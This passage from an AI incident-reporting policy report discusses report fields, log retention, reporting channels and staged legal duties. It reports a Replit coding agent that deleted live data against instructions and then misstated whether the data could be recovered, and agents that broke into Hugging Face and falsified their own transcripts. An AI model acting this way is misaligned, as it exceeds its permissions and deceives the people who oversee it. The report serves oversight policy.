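Lemkin knew what he had told the agent to do, what the lost records were worth and who depended on them. But a user like him can't see the hidden instructions a tool's provider gives its agent, and may not know which version of a model is running.

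As the tool's provider, Replit was in the best position to reconstruct the event. It could check the commands the agent ran, the agent's permissions and whether a backup existed. It could also search for other customers whose agents had deleted live data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly apologised and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones, which suggests that the agent's access was a large part of the problem.

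Replit's agent ran on a language model from another company. That company would know how it had trained the model and whether the model had ignored similar instructions in tests. It might also have received complaints from other companies that build tools with the model. But it would see at most the text that Replit's software exchanged with the model, and that text might not show whether a command would reach a real database or a test copy.

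None of the three could have completed CSET's form alone, so a reporting system would have to let them file separately and then connect their accounts. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that the receiving body give each incident an ID number, which their template uses to link first, follow-up and final reports. The number could also link reports from different companies, although the first company to report would have to pass it on to the others.

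### What agents add

A harmful answer from a chatbot is a piece of text that the user can copy into a report. An agent may take hundreds of steps before it does any damage, and the user may see only the last one. Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan (2025) therefore developed a framework for agents in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. As Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, the framework draws on methods for studying human error and divides the causes of an incident into three kinds:

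- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and learning methods. Perhaps training had rewarded Lemkin's agent for finishing tasks even when it had to ignore a restriction.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, including the agent's tools and any malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. Here, the agent had access to live data.
- **Cognitive errors** occur while the agent works on the task, such as misinterpreting a request. The agent might have treated "make no changes" as applying to the program but not to the database.

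These explanations can all be true at once, but they lead to different remedies. The model's developer would have to change the training, while Replit could remove the agent's access in an afternoon. A clearer instruction might have prevented a misunderstanding, but it would have been a weak safeguard while the agent could still delete everything.

To tell the explanations apart, an investigator needs an activity log with the prompts, the agent's intermediate steps, each command and the result it returned. The investigator should read the log alongside a list of the tools and permissions the agent had at the time. If the log shows that the agent received the instruction and then wrote a plan that treated the database as an exception, a misinterpretation is likely. If the instruction was no longer in the text the model was processing, the fault lies more with the software around the model.

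The agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence. Lemkin's agent wrote afterwards that it had "panicked", but a language model can produce a plausible account of an event without reliable access to its cause. The agent was also wrong about whether the data could be restored.

The OECD's optional criteria cover the level of autonomy, interactions between AI systems and steps to reproduce the incident. CSET's cover safeguards and technical failures. Neither list specifically includes the prompts or the activity log, though a reporter could attach them as supporting material. When an incident involves an agent, the log should be a standard part of the full report.

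### How long to keep logs, and what it costs in privacy

Investigators can't use logs that were deleted before anyone noticed the incident. In 2026 Anthropic took about two months to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the police. If the company had deleted its logs after 30 days, it might never have found the tip or its cause.

The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That would be long enough for the false tip, but perhaps not for incidents that come out through the press. In Abraham and colleagues' data, reports appeared an average of 170 days (about five and a half months) after the event, so many probably appeared after the six months had passed. Companies that follow the Code of Practice must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, but this only helps if they notice the incident before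 deleting the underlying logs.

Keeping everything for five years would be bad for privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and a coding agent's log can contain a customer's whole database. In Lemkin's case, the log could have included details of executives who had never used Replit. Removing names only partly solves this, because attackers can sometimes work out who the people are, as Sidhu and colleagues note. They also acknowledge that collecting less data can make it impossible to trace what happened.

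A reasonable compromise would be for companies to delete full logs after several months but keep those connected to a complaint or a suspected incident for years. The report could include only the relevant extracts, with the rest available to an investigator. Deleting the other logs would still lose evidence of slow harms that nobody notices in time, so companies might keep a less detailed record for longer, such as commands and model versions without the conversations.

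The logs also need protection from the agent and from the company. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified their own transcripts, so an agent should not be able to edit its log. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs in a form that reveals any unauthorised change and recording who opens them. The European Commission's draft guidance gives modifying log files, overwriting training data and turning off monitoring tools as examples of changes that can interfere with an investigation. A company must tell the authority before it makes such a change.

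### A short notice, then the full account

A company that wants to fix a dangerous system quickly has a reason to report early, before it understands the cause. Many reporting systems allow for this by asking for an early notice and a fuller report later. The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires a warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification.

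Sidhu and colleagues would limit the first AI incident report to what a reporter can reasonably know, including the suspected cause and a rough estimate of the harm. The fields could be divided like this:

| | First notice | Full account |
|---|---|---|
| **Times** | When it began and who noticed it when, marked as known, estimated or unknown | Corrected dates, including when the harm ended |
| **System** | Product, version and underlying model, if known | Technical documents, permissions and safeguards at the time |
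| **Cause** | What the system did, and a suspected cause or "unknown" | Sequence of events from the logs, and the root cause |
| **Harm** | Type, rough severity and whether it is continuing | Final amount, duration and any lasting damage |
| **People affected** | Rough numbers of users and non-users | Confirmed numbers and any groups that suffered more |
| **Response** | What the company has done to stop the harm | Permanent fixes and evidence that they work |

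None of the three published forms directly covers whether the harm is continuing, although an authority would need to know this on the first day. Technical documents can come later, because a 100-page description of a model will not help an official decide whether a hospital should switch it off immediately.

Lemkin's first notice would have reported a permanent loss, because the agent had told him so. A follow-up would have corrected this after the recovery. The European Commission's draft guidance deals with a similar uncertainty in critical infrastructure, where the loss of patient records is reportable only if nobody can reliably restore them. If the company still doesn't know after two days whether they can be restored, it should file a first report anyway.

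The European Commission's template also lets a company conclude in its final report that the incident was not reportable after all, and explain why. This makes it less risky to report early. But the authority has to follow up, because a company could file a vague first notice on time and never find the cause.

Both steps need a balance of tick boxes and free text. Sidhu and colleagues worry that an open question about "likely causality" will produce uninformative answers, so they would give reporters a list of possible factors to consider. Free text is still necessary for new kinds of harm. A report that an agent disobeyed an instruction and then gave false information about the damage would probably need both tick boxes and free text.

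### Who notices that something went wrong?

In the cloud services study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported more than a third of the incidents, although engineers design monitors to detect such failures. The share that only people notice may well be higher for harms such as bad medical advice, where the software runs normally and only the user can tell that something went wrong.

Hospitals also rely on several groups of people to identify incidents. Wei and Heim cite an emergency room study in which medical staff identified most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers helped too. Accepting reports only from staff would have made the information less complete.

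Most people who notice a problem do not tell the government. In the European Commission's poll on product problems, about eight times as many consumers told the seller or service provider as told an authority. If AI users do the same, an authority that relies on them to report directly will miss most cases, so it needs companies to pass on serious complaints.

The app's maker may also be the only company that knows how its product differs from the original model. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that companies adapting a general-purpose model can accidentally weaken its safety features. Complaints should therefore go first to the app's maker, and also to the model's developer if the model may be at fault.

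The European Commission's draft guidance has a similar chain for high-risk systems. An organisation that uses a system would have to inform its provider of a serious incident within 24 hours. If the provider did not answer within another 24 hours, the organisation would have to take over the provider's duties, including the report to the authority. This prevents an unresponsive provider from blocking a report, but a small clinic that took over these duties would struggle to explain why software it did not write had failed.

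### Channels for users, staff and researchers

For users, the most convenient channel would be a button in the product. With the user's consent, it could attach the conversation, the time and the model version, leaving the user to say only what happened and whether anyone is in danger. The user should get a reference number and a link to the authority in case the company does nothing. Most users don't have the large audience that helped Lemkin get the attention of Replit's chief executive.

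Some people are harmed by AI apps they never use, such as a rejected job applicant or someone shown in a deepfake. They need a public form that does not require an account, because a report button inside the app does not help them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed a US reporting hub open to the public, researchers, civil society and companies, where only government agencies could see sensitive technical details. Few studies have looked at how to help people with limited technical knowledge report an incident, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

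They also examined the public safety policies of 11 AI developers. Six developers clearly described channels for reporting problems, eight offered rewards for finding flaws, and only four clearly described a way for staff to escalate concerns or blow the whistle. Some companies may have unpublished internal channels, but the figures suggest that outsiders who find a security flaw are often better served than employees who notice something wrong.

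Employees need a channel that bypasses the manager whose project caused the problem and lets an investigator ask questions without revealing who filed the report. Their form can be more technical than the public's. Wei and Heim report that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of aviation workers, such as flight attendants and technicians. AI companies probably do not need that many, but an engineer who reads agent logs will notice different things from a moderator who reads users' complaints.

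Researchers need permission to test a product without being sued or banned, and a place to send the results. Reward programs often provide both for security flaws, but a chatbot's tendency to reinforce delusions may not count as a flaw under their rules. The report form should have space for the exact prompts, the model version and how often the problem occurred. If a prompt produces a harmful answer in 3 of 100 attempts, the problem is real, but an engineer who tries the prompt once will probably see nothing wrong.

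These channels could all feed one system. Wei and Heim give the example of MedWatch, the FDA's reporting program for drugs, which has different forms for different groups. An AI version could have a one-page form for the public and a longer one for companies, as long as both recorded the date, the product and the type of harm in the same way.

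## How could reporting be introduced in stages?

A government could introduce these duties, forms and channels all at once or phase them in over several years. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks.

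Incident reporting makes this dilemma harder because lawmakers need the reports as evidence to write better rules. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident before the break-in at Hugging Face showed how much it leaves out, so three states now have the same gap. But waiting might not have helped, because the gap became obvious when people could compare the definition with a real incident.

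Correcting a law is also slow. On November 18, 2026, less than 11 months after SB 53 took effect, California published recommendations that include expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), new California laws usually start the following January. Faster routes are harder; an urgency clause, for example, needs a two-thirds vote. A change that lawmakers pass in 2027 would therefore normally apply from January 2028, about a year and a half after the break-in.

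### Six ways to stage a duty

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it after regular reviews. That is staging by severity, one of at least six options:

| Staged by | What comes first | What comes later | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Deaths and other serious harm | Lesser harm and near misses | Proposal by Bommasani and colleagues |
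| Company size | Large companies | Smaller ones | SB 53's penalties cover only large developers |
| Sector | Uses that are ready for rules | Other uses | The EU's separate dates for sensitive decisions and regulated products |
| Detail | A short notice | Causes, logs and technical documents | The EU's Code of Practice |
| Penalties | A duty without fines | Full enforcement | The EU's rules for the largest models, which had a year without enforcement |
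| Publication | Combined figures | Individual reports | California's yearly summaries, with no second step planned |

A law can combine several of these, but some combinations leave gaps. Exempting small companies from reporting deaths makes little sense, because a death caused by a small company's product can reveal as much as one caused by a large company's. It makes more sense to ask small companies for less detail. Bommasani and colleagues would also require more supporting documentation for more severe incidents.

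Delaying penalties gives companies time to learn a new form, but the delay should protect only honest mistakes. From the first day, a regulator should be able to punish concealment, such as Cruise's failure to report that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

The order of the steps also matters. In a commentary on a proposed US framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns against overriding state laws before the federal rules are ready. If that happened, companies might have no working duty to report to anyone until the federal rules took effect.

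### Medical devices: additions over three decades

The FDA's rules for medical devices grew in steps, usually after someone had found a weakness in the previous ones:

| In effect from | Step | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Manufacturers and importers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Reporting had been voluntary |
| 1991 | Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer | Manufacturers did not hear about many failures |
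| 1996 | A revised rule applies a common reporting standard to manufacturers and hospitals | The two groups had worked under different standards |
| 2002 | The FDA launches MedSun, a network of hospitals whose staff it trains to report | Many hospitals still reported little |
| 2015 | Manufacturers must file electronically | Paper reports were slow to process and search |
| 2018 | Manufacturers can combine many malfunction reports in quarterly summaries | Repetitive reports took up a lot of time |

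The 1991 step followed a 1986 GAO study, which found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. More serious problems were even less likely to be reported. Without an outside audit, the FDA might have read the small number of reports as a sign that devices were safe.

Hospitals were the obvious place to look for device failures, but adding them to the reporting system took seven years. An AI law could avoid a similar delay by setting a date for the first audit.

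The FDA's attempts to reduce paperwork also made its public data less complete. From the late 1990s, it let some manufacturers file summaries that did not appear in its main public database. It ended this program in 2019, after Kaiser Health News reported on it, and released millions of records. Before then, a doctor searching the database could have concluded that a device had few problems when its manufacturer had reported thousands.

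### CIRCIA: a duty that has not started

The US government relied on companies to report cyberattacks voluntarily until breaches such as those at SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline raised concerns about how little it knew, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Congress responded with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which left the details to be decided later.

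CIRCIA gives organisations 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. But these duties begin only once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) finishes a rule that settles who must report and what counts. The rule has moved slowly:

- **March 2022:** The president signed CIRCIA.
- **April 2024:** CISA published a draft, CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024). The law firm Venable (2024) expected a final rule by about October 4, 2025, and CISA expected it to take effect in early 2026.
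- **October 2025:** CISA missed the legal deadline for the final rule.
- **May 2026:** CISA missed a second target. In July the government set a third, for September.
- **October 1, 2026:** The final rule went to the White House for review.
- **November 10, 2026:** The review was still pending, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

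A shutdown of CISA's parent department caused part of the delay. The draft's broad scope also made the rule harder to finish. The draft covered 16 sectors and included most organisations above the government's size limit for a small business, as well as some smaller ones, such as certain hospitals and defence contractors. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope and fewer duplicate reports. About 72,000 of the defence contractors already report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*).

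CISA has tried to deal with the overlap. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). In early October, however, the final text was still not public, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so companies had to prepare from a draft that was two and a half years old.

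CISA's estimates give an idea of how many reports it is missing because of the delay. Utility Dive reports that CISA expected 210,525 reports over 11 years from up to 316,244 organisations, an average of about 19,000 a year, or 1,600 for each month of delay. The number missed early on may be higher, since CISA expected tens of thousands of reports in the first year, according to Federal News Network's *CISA’s cyber incident reporting rules will apply to 316K entities*. Some organisations will have reported voluntarily, so CISA has not lost all of this information.

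The rule would cost industry about $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion over the same 11 years. *CIRCIA* (Jaikaran, 2024) compares this $2.6 billion total with the estimated $450 billion or more that cybercrime would cost the United States in 2024 alone. At about $236 million a year, the rule would pay for itself if it reduced those losses by roughly 0.05%. That seems achievable, but it depends on someone acting on the reports. In September 2026, CISA was still trying to fill hundreds of critical vacancies, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

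Congress could have started with a narrower reporting duty in 2022, for example one covering hospitals and pipelines, while CISA worked out the rules for other sectors. Instead, every sector has had to wait for the disputes about scope to end.

### What should come first for AI?

Proposals for AI incident reporting differ on where to begin. *AI incident reporting*, by Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, recommends that the British government first report incidents in its own public services, such as an AI system wrongly stopping someone's benefits. The government could do this by expanding its existing standard for recording the algorithms it uses. It would also ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps are, and build the capacity to investigate incidents.

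That capacity could include a pilot database, which would focus on the most urgent gap and might later collect reports from all UK regulators. Public services are an easy place to start because the government needs no company's consent. But they may have few of the incidents that worry frontier developers, so the pilot would provide little evidence about AI agents escaping from tests.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would start with a broad voluntary system. Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* proposes a national hub at NIST, the federal standards agency. The hub would use the OECD's definition of an incident and also accept reports of hazards. Reporters could submit a lot of information but would have to provide very little, and they could choose to reveal their names only to the hub's staff. Employees would also get protection from retaliation.

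Bommasani and colleagues prefer to start with narrow criteria, because broad criteria in other fields have sometimes produced too many trivial reports. They would require developers to report and let users report voluntarily. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 on similar grounds and argues that rules should respond to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. But a narrow definition can exclude evidence of a new risk, as SB 53's did with the Hugging Face break-in.

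Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers let agencies widen the criteria themselves. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can advise lawmakers on which companies the law should cover, but the legislature has to make the change, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

They also suggest that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tested its product thoroughly before release and published a summary. This suggestion seems weaker, because tests before release mostly look for known problems, whereas reports are most valuable when they reveal something the tests missed. Incidents can also happen during testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Letting developers that test well file a shorter form would be safer than exempting them.

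### Who sorts the reports?

According to *Trust but Verify*, the method for triaging incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Triage means deciding which reports need attention first, and a poor method could leave an urgent warning waiting behind routine ones. The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and one of the paper's writers has since moved there.

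The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident reporting from incident response, and triage has to connect the two. For each new report, a regulator could ask whether the harm is continuing, whether the same flaw could soon hurt someone else, and whether anyone outside the company can do something about it. The answer to all three might be yes for a theft of model weights, so an official should phone the company and warn likely targets. Anthropic's visa applications would have been less urgent once Anthropic had stopped the model and told the State Department, but would still deserve an investigation.

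The answers should decide the order, rather than severity alone. A death six months ago is more serious than an AI agent trying to get into a hospital's network today, but the hospital needs help sooner.

Triage also needs money. CISA estimates that its program will cost the government $1.2 billion, or about $5,700 per expected report. The estimate for the San Francisco hospital allowed one hour, at $60, for reading and analysing a report. The figures are not directly comparable, since CISA's includes running the whole program, but judging by both, a few minutes of reading will probably not be enough for serious incidents.

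### Open models and agents

The three US state laws decide which models to cover by the computing power used in training. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's RAISE Act, argues that this misses much of the danger from AI agents. The paper, written for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, cites a University of Toronto demonstration from June 2026 in which AI models that anyone can download powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread.

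The proposed rules would depend on how independently an agent acts, where it operates and which tools it can use. They could cover an agent built on a small model if it controlled a company's payments, but might not cover a much larger model that only summarised documents.

Developers often cannot see how a model is used once people have downloaded its weights. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including companies that adapt or run a model. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that websites that host models could publish how often people download or use each one. These figures could help researchers estimate exposure, which is missing from most records, though they would not reveal incidents.

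Expanding the list of reporters will still leave some incidents unreported. Someone who deliberately releases an AI-powered worm does not intend to report it, and the model's host knows only that somebody downloaded the model. The victim is more likely to report the attack. In November 2026, CISA revised its voluntary cyber incident form to include more detailed questions about how an attack worked. A question about signs of an AI agent would be easy to add, and it would begin to provide the data that researchers lacked when they tried to count AI-enabled attacks on financial firms.

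### Should the first stage be voluntary?

A voluntary system can start quickly because nobody has to define the exact limits of a legal duty first. CISA was able to revise its form while CIRCIA was waiting for approval, and says the changes draw on feedback it has received over the years. Companies can also learn how reports are handled before they can be fined for mistakes, and the regulator can use that time to rewrite questions that many of them misunderstand.

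However, a voluntary stage may never end. Most American railroads had not joined the close-call system 15 years after it began, and the US government relied on voluntary reports of cyber incidents until major attacks convinced officials that these were not enough. Companies content with a voluntary system have little reason to support the next stage.

Voluntary reports also come disproportionately from careful companies. Suppose a careful developer has 100 incidents in a year, detects 80 and reports 40, while a careless one has 300, detects 60 and reports 3. The regulator would receive about 13 times as many reports from the safer company. A form designed around those reports would fit the careful company's problems and might have no place for the careless company's.

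Starting a narrow reporting duty and a wide voluntary channel together avoids some of this. Companies would have to report the worst incidents from the start, while questions for later stages were tested in the voluntary channel. The law should also set a date for each expansion and allow a short extension only if the regulator publishes its reasons. Deadlines alone may not be enough, as CIRCIA shows, so the narrow duty should not depend on finishing the wider rules.

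### An example schedule

The schedule below combines these proposals with lessons from reporting on devices and cybersecurity. No government has adopted it, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Duty | Data gained | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Serious harm** (year 1) | Large developers send a short notice about deaths, serious injuries and control incidents that affect outsiders. Government departments report on their own AI. Others can report voluntarily. | How well the definitions and form work, and who finds incidents first | Two reviewers agree on what is reportable, with a score of at least 0.6. Staff triage 95% of urgent reports within a day. |
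| **2. Causes and near misses** (year 2) | The same developers look for incidents, keep logs, send full accounts and report serious near misses. | Causes, and the time between an event and its detection | Outsiders are first to find fewer than 20% of known serious incidents. Companies detect at least 80% of planted test cases. |
| **3. Products and agents** (years 3 and 4) | Companies that build or run high-risk products and agents report too. Model hosts share figures on use. | Harm in ordinary use, exposure, and flaws that several products share | Staff can link 90% of reports to an underlying model. Triage is still as fast as in stage 1. |
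| **4. Publication** (from year 5) | The regulator publishes serious incidents with company names after a fix, and near misses without names. | Independent checks by researchers and journalists | There is no further stage. Every two years, an outside audit decides which requirements to keep. |

Fines for hiding an incident would apply from the first day, while fines for honest errors on the form would start in stage 2.

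Before stage 1, officials could test the definition on past cases. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* recommends walking through how incidents unfold and checking who could observe what at each point. This exercise takes days and could reveal gaps like the one California found in its law only after a real incident.

The stage 1 agreement score corrects for chance. Suppose two reviewers sort 100 reports. Both call 35 reportable and both call 45 not reportable, so they agree on 80. Each reviewer calls 45 of the 100 reportable in total, so they would agree on about 50.5% if they chose at random in those proportions (0.45 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55).

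**Score = (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.60**

In MIT's small test, the two reviewers agreed only weakly on severity before they discussed their answers, with an agreement score of 0.31. If regulators agreed that weakly about what must be reported, companies would struggle to know what the law required, and widening the reporting duty would add to the confusion.

Stage 1 could easily produce too few reports to show whether a definition works. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, and serious incidents may be rare, so the regulator might have only ten mandatory reports after a year. It could also test the definition on voluntary reports and past incidents, but the past incidents would probably be easy to classify if the people who wrote the definition had them in mind.

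The main difficulty in stage 2 is that companies have an incentive to find fewer incidents, and a duty to look for them is hard to enforce. According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU's Code of Practice already asks companies to monitor news reports, research and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a clear way to report. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that American state laws do not say what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep. CIRCIA's draft rule would require organisations to keep records of reported incidents for two years, which would be a reasonable minimum for AI.

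It is harder to check that companies are looking for incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The share of incidents that outsiders find first is only a partial check, because it leaves out incidents that everyone misses. Stage 2 therefore also needs planted cases, in which an independent assessor adds signs of a fake incident to a company's test logs and sees whether its staff notice. Staff may get better at finding planted cases than real ones, so the assessor would have to keep changing the planted cases.

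Stage 3 would burden small companies most. CISA estimates that its rule would cost industry $1.4 billion, or about $6,700 per report, including the cost of learning the rules. A startup with five employees might otherwise spend that money on safety, or might decide not to build agents at all. The regulator could require only the one-page first notice from small companies unless someone had died or the same flaw had appeared elsewhere. It could also begin with products that act on their own in areas such as healthcare and finance, and exempt a shop that uses a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours.

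Publication in stage 4 could undo some of the trust built in earlier stages. Engineers may write less candidly if they expect a journalist to read the report a year later, and attackers could learn from an account of a flaw that other companies have not yet fixed. Publishing a separate summary instead of the original report would reduce both risks. But if the regulator keeps every report secret until year 5, it could miss a pattern for years, and nobody else would be able to notice it. The regulator should therefore publish combined figures from the first year onward and give an outside auditor access to the full reports.

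The auditor should also be able to remove requirements. If nobody has used a field on the form for two years, the regulator can probably drop it. Categories for rare disasters are an exception, since one such as stolen model weights could stay empty for a decade and still be worth keeping.
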